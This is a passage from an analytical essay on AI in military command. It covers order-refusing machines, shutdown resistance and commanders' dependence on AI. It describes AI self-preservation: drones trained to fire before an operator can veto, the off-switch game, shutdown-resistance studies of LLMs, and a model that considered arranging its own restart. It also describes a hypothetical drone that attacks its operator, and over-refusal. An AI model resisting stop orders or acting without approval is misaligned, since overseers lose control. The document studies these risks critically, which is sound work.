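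Models seem to recognise blatant crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi and colleagues in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations of humanitarian law, such as targeting civilians. Refusal rates were high, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an explanation in 80 percent of cases. However, the prompts made the violations obvious, and a commander with criminal intentions can word her orders more carefully.

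Unlawful orders are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can make most refusals mistaken. Suppose that 100 of a million orders are unlawful. A machine that refuses 99 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones will make 99 correct refusals and 9,999 mistaken ones. Only about one in a hundred of the machine's refusals is justified, so officers will soon look for a way to switch it off.

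A narrower rule does better. Suppose the machine refuses only in blatant cases, catching half of the unlawful orders but wrongly refusing just one lawful order in 100,000. It will then refuse 50 orders correctly and about 10 by mistake, so about five in six refusals are justified. It will also fail to stop 50 crimes. These numbers are invented, but they show why soldiers' duty to refuse covers only manifestly unlawful orders, and why a much broader rule, like the one O'Keefe and colleagues propose, is harder to apply in combat than in an office.

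### Refusals that an enemy provokes

If a drone won't attack a vessel that carries a red cross, the enemy has a reason to paint red crosses on patrol boats. Misusing the emblem is illegal, and people have used it to deceive human soldiers too. But a machine applies its rule consistently, so once the enemy learns that three people in orange life jackets make the drone hold its fire, he can use the trick against every drone that runs the same software. He could also feed the drone false positions so that his boats appear to be inside a protected zone.

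Part of the answer is to let people with better information correct the drone. If the commander can see from another camera that the red cross is fresh paint on a missile boat, she should be able to get the refusal lifted. This brings back the problem of the robot on the table. A second officer should therefore probably have to approve the override, as with any order that loosens a limit, though there may be no time for that during an attack on the convoy.

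### Who writes the rule

When a machine refuses an order, it carries out a decision that someone made earlier. Hegseth's complaint about veto power is partly about this, and it deserves a serious answer even from people who dislike how he treated Anthropic. Voters can't remove the engineer who decided which orders a drone will reject the way they can remove a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

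The objection that a machine's refusal takes authority from its commander is much weaker when the machine's rule only repeats the law. A commander has no authority to order a massacre, so a drone that refuses to carry one out takes no authority from her. But someone must still decide what the law means in doubtful cases. If the supplier decides, an unelected company gains influence. The defense department could decide instead, but then it can rewrite the rule whenever the rule is inconvenient, and in a coup the plotters may control the department and its lawyers.

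A legislature is better placed than a supplier to decide which orders military machines must refuse. It could list a small number of them, such as orders to fire on people who have surrendered or on the legislature itself, and require its own vote to change the list. The armed forces would know the list in advance, whereas the first Boeing 737 MAX pilots were not told about MCAS, the flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down. Suppliers could still decline to sell their products for other uses, but they would do so through contracts rather than hidden behaviour in the model. The list would not fully protect against a coup, because a legislature can be complicit or absent, but plotters would have to capture one more institution.

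### Refusing by stopping and reporting

A machine's actions after it refuses an order matter as much as when it refuses. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone over a future massacre like My Lai and describe three roles it could play. As a tool, it would film the village. As a coach, it would tell the soldiers that they were shooting at civilians, and they could ignore it. As an enforcer, it would threaten to shoot the soldiers, as Thompson did at My Lai. A drone that reported the officer to higher headquarters would fall between coach and enforcer, because he could still act but would risk consequences.

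Thompson was right, but a machine that can turn its weapons on its own side is dangerous whenever it misreads a scene. An enemy could also try to trick it into doing so, which would help them far more than provoking a refusal. A safer rule would let the machine refuse to act, explain why, and report to someone outside the immediate chain of command. It would not let the machine attack anyone, take over other vehicles, or prevent people from carrying out the order themselves.

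A mistake then does much less harm and somebody can correct it, just as a needless climb delays a fighter pilot by only a few seconds. The exception is a machine whose inaction can kill. If the drone wrongly refuses to shoot down a missile, the convoy may not survive long enough for anyone to review the report. There is a good case for not letting machines refuse purely defensive fire at objects on legal grounds, since firing at a missile is hardly ever a crime.

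Sending reports to the next commander up works when a lieutenant has lost control of himself, but not when generals are conspiring. Reports about the use of force at home might therefore go to a court or a legislative committee at the same time. Jamming can block any of these reports, so the drone should also store a copy that the officer concerned can't erase.

The soldiers at My Lai killed with rifles, so a drone that only withheld its fire would have saved nobody, but one that also reported the killing might have. Thompson's angry radio messages reached the officer in charge of the operation, who told the company to stop, although the army then concealed the massacre for more than a year.

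## When a machine's goal conflicts with its orders

A drone that refuses by design, as in "Machines that refuse orders", applies a rule that somebody chose. Software can also resist an order without such a rule, because obeying would prevent it from achieving its goal. It can do this while pursuing exactly the goal its designers set, without misreading the commander's intent or drifting from its task as in "How an intermediary can change an order".

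### Why a stop order counts as a loss

Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a drone to destroy missile launchers. The drone's software tries actions in a simulator, earns points for good results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. It earns 10 points for each launcher it destroys and nothing for anything else. The drone's operator calls off half of the attacks, so an attack that waits for her approval earns 5 points on average, while one that goes ahead without it earns 10.

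This difference can shape the drone's behaviour even if its software has no concept of an operator or of itself. In some training runs the drone happens to fire quickly, before the operator reacts. Those runs earn more points, so training makes quick firing more common. After thousands of runs, the operator may have three seconds to intervene, although no engineer asked for that.

Software that plans ahead can reach the same result by calculation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine with no built-in survival instinct can still avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. They quote Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

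Engineers can subtract points for disobedience, but a penalty that is large enough for one target may be too small for another. With a penalty of 8 for firing without approval, an unapproved attack earns 2 points and waiting earns 5, so the drone waits. If engineers later add a rarer launcher worth 30 points, waiting earns 15 and an unapproved attack earns 22, so the drone attacks. A penalty also covers only the actions that the engineers thought to list.

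They could instead reward the drone for stopping. If it earns 10 points whether it destroys the launcher or obeys an order to stop, it loses nothing by obeying. Nate Soares and colleagues studied adjustments of this general kind in 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a machine that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. If the reward for stopping is slightly too large, the machine has a reason to bring about its own shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proves three theorems on this difficulty. They suggest that machines meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

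### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a drone whose goal conflicted with its orders at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. By the society's account, he described training the drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. In Hamilton's story, the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

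Many news outlets reported this as a test that had taken place. On 2 June the society added a notice, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters the same, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*.

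Hamilton also said that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He is partly right. No test is needed to see that an operator's veto lowers a score that rewards only destroyed missile sites, or that a penalty for one way around the veto doesn't cover others. But whether real training would produce such a drone is an empirical question that a story can't settle. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as possible targets, and the drone would have to attack them often enough in training for the software to learn that doing so raised its score. Its designers would also have to make the odd choice to require approval for firing at missile sites but not at anything else.

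The War Zone similarly asked why the drone would lose points for attacking its own side when the designers could have blocked such attacks entirely. Like the 12-mile limit in the strait order, a ban on attacking friendly forces should be a limit that no reward can outweigh.

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that the incident could have happened as Hamilton described. He told DefenseScoop that the review under Directive 3000.09 "would have caught anything like this" (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*). Paul Scharre, who helped develop Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in these programs rarely comes from reaching some higher understanding and turning against the controller. More often, he said, the program follows its directions literally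 or finds a flaw in its reward. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose.

Scharre's example is much less dramatic than Hamilton's story, but the logic is the same. A drone could fire too fast for its operator to keep up without having any grudge against her, just as a program can pause a game without one. Shanahan's confidence in the review seems reasonable for a drone that shoots its operator, since almost any tester would notice. Testers could more easily miss a drone that left her too little time to respond.

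### The off-switch game

Hamilton's imaginary drone gains nothing from listening to its operator, because its score fully defines success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a machine that aims to serve a person's interests but is uncertain what those interests are. A stop order gives this machine useful information, since the person has presumably seen something wrong with its plan.

They modelled this as a game between one person and one machine. The machine moves first and has three choices:

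- **Act** at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene.
- **Switch itself off**, which has a value of zero.
- **Wait:** it proposes the action, and the person either allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose the drone in the strait is considering an attack on a vessel. Its software puts the probability that the vessel is hostile at 0.9, in which case the attack is worth +10 to the commander. The probability that it is a fishing boat is 0.1, and then the attack is worth −20. If the commander never makes a mistake, the choices compare as follows:

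Act: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is better by 2, the harm to fishing boats that the commander prevents (0.1 × 20). The drone still carries out every good attack because she approves them all.

The same reasoning applies in general. Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, which the machine doesn't know. Acting yields the average of *U*, while waiting for a faultless person yields the average of max(*U*, 0), because she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it, for a value of zero, when *U* is negative. The second average is never lower than the first or than zero, and it is higher than both whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even if the software assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the vessel being hostile, waiting yields 9.99 and acting yields 9.97.

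The result holds only if the decision to stop the machine reflects a judgment about the action. If a random event such as lightning switched the machine off, waiting could never beat the better of the other two choices. Jamming is similar, because a lost link doesn't show whether an attack is a good idea. A drone designed on this principle would need to treat an order to stop differently from silence.

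### A commander who makes mistakes

Now suppose the commander stops 30 percent of the good attacks and allows 30 percent of the bad ones.

Wait: 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7

Acting still yields 7, so the machine does better without her checks. They gain 1.4 by sparing fishing boats but lose 2.7 by blocking attacks she would have wanted.

With an error rate of *e*, waiting yields 9 − 11*e*. This falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18 percent. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

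| Probability that the attack is right | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless commander | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Whether the machine defers depends on how uncertain it is about what the commander wants and how reliable it thinks she is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of a person's wishes and knows she is irrational.

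The drone's estimate of its commander's error rate matters, and it can be wrong. Suppose the drone's records show that she called off three in ten attacks on vessels that later proved hostile. The software might put her error rate at 30 percent. But if she called off those attacks because of ceasefire talks that the drone had no information about, none of those decisions was a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't always defer to humans. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A navy would want its software to trust a commander's judgment far more than a toddler's, but the off-switch game doesn't guarantee that it will.

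They also modelled a milder kind of human error than the one in the 30 percent example, assuming that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That assumption is doubtful for someone under fire. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops it and works out the machine's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. An orchestrator with ten vehicles has many possible actions. Armed forces also buy such software for its speed, so they will be tempted to make it more confident, which weakens its reason to wait.

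### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the machine is already trying to serve the person's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. This is probably the most serious objection for military use. An engineer can easily write a score that rewards destroying missile sites, but nobody knows how to write one that rewards serving the commander's interests. Hamilton's drone had the goal of destroying missile sites, so the theorem wouldn't have helped its operator.

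Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds that even a machine with the right goal may not defer to a human, because it may treat the human's signal as unreliable. In his example, a software assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Her answer might be misleading because the line is noisy or because people sometimes misstate what they want. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 percent, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The error rate on a jammed radio could easily be that high.

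Designers made machines uncertain about a person's goals because they couldn't specify those goals correctly. Neth observes that they must now give the machine the correct starting probabilities about those goals, which is presumably just as hard. He also distinguishes learning from an order from deferring to it, since a machine may have good reason to take an order to stop into account and still go ahead.

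Another difficulty arises when the machine and the person know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, describes an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. Code that suits the system scores 3 on the old one and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system and scores −5, while old code on the new system scores −1. If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving, so she approves only when she has the new system, and the average score is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

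In the strait, the drone can see the vessel's deck, and the commander knows about the ceasefire talks. Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, the machine can always defer without losing anything. That is a good reason to send the commander the video and not just a label. But they also prove that giving the person only some of the missing information can make the machine's best policy less deferential.

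In the original game, waiting also carries no penalty. If the commander needs 12 seconds to reply and the convoy loses more than 2 points because of the delay, acting scores higher than waiting, even if she never makes a mistake.

Some researchers would accept a less obedient machine. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can outperform one that follows literal instructions. That may be acceptable for booking a hotel, but a military commander's right to stop an attack doesn't depend on her being right more often than the software. She has the authority, and she answers for the result. Designers therefore shouldn't let a comparison such as 7 against 5.7 decide whether the machine obeys her.

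### From laboratory tests to military systems

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told seven recent AI models to stop partway through software tasks. Most of the models nearly always complied, but none complied every time, and some kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine. Clearer instructions to put stopping first ended such resistance in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, but only reduced it in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, where a language model controlled a robot dog.

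Thorstad argued in June, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that the evidence for concern about shutdown resistance was thin. The most comprehensive study at the time, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), used a single task with nothing important at stake, and in his reading the problem was largely confined to one of the thirteen models. Biyani and colleagues have since partly answered him by using three sets of tasks and six kinds of stop request. However, all their tasks were in software engineering, and the test software blocked the models' commands, so carrying on could do no harm.

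A military system may be safer than these experiments in one important way, because its shutdown doesn't have to depend on the model. A language model only produces output, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that output resisting a shutdown has no effect until the surrounding program executes it. A drone's designers can have ordinary code check the signature on a stop order and cut the weapon's power without any input from the model.

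The military case is harder in other ways, because an enemy will send false orders to stop. When Biyani and colleagues gave models no means of checking where a request came from, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to halt with false ones. A commander needs a drone that obeys genuine orders to stop and rejects false ones, and a score on only one of these abilities could mislead her.

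The main test also began when the stop request arrived, so it couldn't detect a system that had discouraged its operator from sending one. This matters for an orchestrator because it writes the reports the commander uses to decide whether to stop it. And the models were pursuing goals they had just received in their instructions, so the results are weak evidence about goals a model might have picked up in training.

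Models may behave differently when they can recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked other models to judge whether the recorded sessions looked like tests. These models recognised the standard software tasks much more easily than sessions from real developers' work. A military exercise on a familiar range with a scheduled start might be as easy to recognise as the standard tasks.

Even a low failure rate can matter over a long operation. If an orchestrator ignores one stop order in 200 and receives 40 a night, it will ignore one about every five nights on average. If the failures come mostly in one kind of situation, such as when an attack is nearly complete, repeating the order may not help.

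### Do military systems have goals of this kind?

Sceptics have a good case about the software in most existing weapons. An autopilot compares the aircraft's position with the next waypoint and moves the control surfaces. If it receives a valid order to return, it replaces the waypoint without calculating whether returning would leave its mission unfinished. The assignment software that sent the boat south does minimise a cost function, but it chooses only among pairings of vehicles and areas, so ignoring the commander is not one of its options.

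Reinforcement learning weakens this case somewhat, as the fast-firing drone shows. Software trained this way can learn to act as if it were avoiding stops without representing them at all. But engineers can look for this behavior in a narrow system, because they know its few possible actions and can measure, for example, how much time it leaves the operator to intervene.

Agents that use general models are different because they can read a message about a coming shutdown, work out what it means for their task, and choose from a wide range of actions. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant learned from a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher,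 and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to complete the move to the new system.

A conscientious staff officer would do most of that before going on leave. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behaviour didn't amount to misalignment, meaning a departure from what people intend. But he said a model that considers and prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The case also suggests that an agent can include its own continuation in its planning without having a military objective or a score for destroying things.

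A general model will not necessarily resist being stopped. Thorstad points out that a machine may have many goals, and some, such as respect for people's preferences, can outweigh the advantage of staying on. Developers train models to follow instructions, and the low failure rates suggest that this training mostly works. No armed force has publicly reported an agent that resisted a stop order in service, but this is weak evidence because such incidents could be kept secret.

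Both views can be right about the same fleet, because a drone may have a simple autopilot while the orchestrator that directs it runs on a general model. An order to stop is a branch in the autopilot's code, but *The Law of Stop* argues that even a firm instruction to a general model is "only another consideration the model weighs". An orchestrator may also have to stop other software agents, and Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports a study in which models defied orders to delete another model. If a commander can reach the drone only through the orchestrator, the autopilot's simplicity doesn't ensure that her order to stop will reach it.

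## How commanders come to depend on the intermediary

An orchestrator can end up making a commander's decisions while obeying every order. Suppose the naval commander's software stops whenever she tells it to, keeps her boat 12 miles off the correct coast and never fires without her approval. Over six hours one night, it recommends 40 changes to the search, and she approves them all. By morning, the software has decided where both vehicles went and which contacts she looked at, even though she authorised every step.

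### Options that never reach the screen

Suppose the drone detects 14 vessels. The software classifies 11 as fishing boats and shows the commander only the other three. If one of the 11 is laying mines, studying those three carefully will not help her find it.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes this problem in targeting and argues that doctrine on delegation misses it. Doctrine specifies who may decide but assumes that the person deciding can see the alternatives. When the software displays a single "best" target, the commander can only approve or reject it.

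The wording of an option also affects the commander's decision. "Probable patrol vessel, attack recommended" and "unidentified vessel, 40 percent chance of a fishing boat" could describe the same contact. The effort each answer takes matters too. Talbert points out that if approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five, people will mostly approve.

The software also sets the pace. If a new recommendation arrives every minute, the commander has a minute for each, however difficult the decision. She could take longer, but her superiors may judge her on how many targets she gets through. Talbert thinks this pressure comes more from the institution than from the software, and that no display will protect her judgment if exercising that judgment damages her career.

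### Automation bias and situation awareness

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by attacking a fishing boat that the software has labelled a patrol vessel. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared. Talbert's problem is different because a commander can't weigh a target she never sees, even if she has no automation bias.

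More reliable software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is understandable, because checking a system that is nearly always right feels like a waste of time.

The commander may also lose situation awareness, her grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. If she plotted each contact herself, she would know roughly where everything was at 03:00, but if she only watches the software do it, she has to reconstruct the picture before she can intervene. Richard and colleagues report that more automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that people recover less well when it fails. A study that covered only routine nights would therefore make the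 software look better than it is.

A change of watch makes it harder to tell a system's inferences from its observations. Richard and colleagues describe a system that passes both to the relieving officer without marking which is which. An officer who takes over at midnight might see a patrol vessel on the map and not know that no sensor has detected it since 22:00. A human colleague might have said that the vessel was only presumed to be there.

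### An experiment on 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden pictures and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. Michael Horowitz is also the official who presented the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

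In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing, and whether the advice was correct.

The main measure was how often people changed their answers. With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI did so an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right.

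These differences are fairly small, and the traits the researchers measured explained very little of the variation between people. Changing an answer is the right response to good advice, so it is not the same as automation bias. The participants were also members of the public doing a single task, with no lives at stake.

### Experiments with soldiers

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university.

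| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice (share of all trials counted) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right (share of all trials counted) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser had finished testing (8.5 percent of the time) than when it had not (4.6 percent). These results are encouraging, but training may not explain them, because the cadets were volunteers from one country who took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

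The 44.4 percent in the last row of the table may not show widespread distrust of good advice, because it seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

Israeli personnel showed clearer signs of distrust in two experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 of them used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to discount the AI's advice, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations to the display made them less averse to the advice and more thoughtful about it.

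A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching. He quoted the paper's reference to reports that Israeli operators approved Gaza targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

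In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people in simulated strikes received random advice from a robot, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. However, researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre, who also used realistic simulations, found that people sometimes gave the AI's data no weight.

Some of this disagreement may arise because participants had different amounts of time to develop trust. In a medical experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues built up trust deliberately. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 percent with correct suggestions to 45.5 percent with wrong ones, and that of inexperienced radiologists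 fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

A commander who has used the same orchestrator for six months is more like the radiologists than the cadets, whose adviser was right only about half the time and had no track record for them to rely on. The cadets' results therefore provide little evidence about dependence that grows with use.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Commanders depend on software partly because they have too many vehicles to watch. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many vehicles one operator can handle. It uses neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it alone again.

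vehicles per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each vehicle can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 vehicles. While the first vehicle runs by itself, she can spend 10 seconds on each of the other six and return just in time.

This leaves her no time to think about anything else, or even to look away. It also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

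- **Switching.** She has to remember what each vehicle was doing. If that takes 5 seconds, the effective interaction time is 15 seconds and the limit falls to 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.
- **Clustering.** Vehicles don't ask for help in turn. If each of seven needs attention at random one-seventh of the time, at least two will need it at once about 26 percent of the time.
- **Combat.** If neglect time falls to 20 seconds when the shooting starts, the limit is 3, and she has four vehicles too many.
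- **Stakes.** The formula treats 10 seconds spent adjusting a route and 10 seconds spent approving an attack as the same kind of work.

The formula gives absurd results for an orchestrator. Suppose an orchestrator runs 40 vehicles for ten minutes at a time and then needs a minute of the commander's attention. The formula implies that she could supervise 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11 orchestrators, or 440 vehicles. But she would know almost nothing about what any vehicle was doing, and the ten minutes might only measure how long problems take to reach her.

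### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then a new combat system that combined radar tracks and displayed them to the crew. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

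The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Aegis tracked the airliner accurately. The airliner was sending a civilian identification signal, but a crew member also picked up a military signal that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The military signal may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. The device that requested identification signals did not follow a selected target automatically, so the operator had to move its range setting by hand. He may still have had it set to the airfield's range.

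A sailor aboard the USS Vincennes announced that an aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it could be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else objected. Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, and three others agreed, although it was climbing. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first report of a descent, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He had less than five minutes to make the decision, and the aircraft had not answered his warnings.

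Crowe found no culpable conduct on the ship and held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He thought neither the false identification nor the altitude error had decided the outcome, but he recommended redesigning the displays to help with rapid decisions and suggested that they show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Crowe had a stake in the matter because he had told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

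Crowe's review of the Vincennes case says that identifying the type of aircraft was a matter for human judgment, and that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and cite the case as one of people rejecting a machine's correct answer. The crew, who stood between the machine and the commander, had accurate altitude data but misreported it. Rogers depended on them because he had no time to check the numbers himself.

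### The Patriot shootdowns

The opposite failure happened in 2003, when people trusted wrong information from a machine. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen in total.

Patriot's software classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. The battery crews let the engagements go ahead. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

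The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

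With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very reliable software would raise many false alarms. If it misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Two of the 11 actual engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 percent reported by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

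Crews had some warning, because about 12 hours before the British aircraft was lost, a Patriot battery automatically fired at a nonexistent target before its crew could override it, according to logs quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004). The same article reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence blamed American firing doctrine and training. An Army briefing recommended running the batteries manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

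The task force likewise wanted more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It was right not to blame only the crews, who had done roughly what the Army taught them. But manual control also carries a risk. The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and a crew that stops to question every alarm may let a real missile through.

### Maven and the war with Iran

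Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, lets a small staff handle far more targets than before. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used it to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The war with Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, tested the system on a much larger scale.

Cameron Stanley, the Department of War's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He did not say how many of these the software found or recommended. Maven also displays maps, combines intelligence and lets headquarters share their work, so its support for a strike doesn't mean that AI selected the target.

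Stanley's figures for speed are hard to compare because they may refer to different steps. He says that the software cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and elsewhere that it cut the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. Neither figure measures how long a person spent examining each target.

The number of strikes doesn't show whether people reviewed targets carefully either. If the 13,000 strikes took six weeks, that is about 310 a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 52 hours of work a day, which seven people could do in eight-hour shifts. Careful review was therefore possible in principle, but Stanley doesn't say how many people reviewed targets, how many targets they rejected or how many strikes were mistakes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

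A deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, made these omissions more serious. The press soon linked the strike to the Pentagon's use of AI for targeting, but no firm public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target. Stanley's statement doesn't mention the strike.

To establish what part AI played, investigators would need to know where the target came from. If it was on an old list that people had compiled, faster software might only have brought an existing mistake to the commander sooner. If a model misread recent images, the mistake came from the software. In both cases, investigators would also need to know what the reviewer could see and whether there was time to compare it with a current map. Knowing that a human approved the target would not answer any of these questions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can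 authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

### AI on the planning staff

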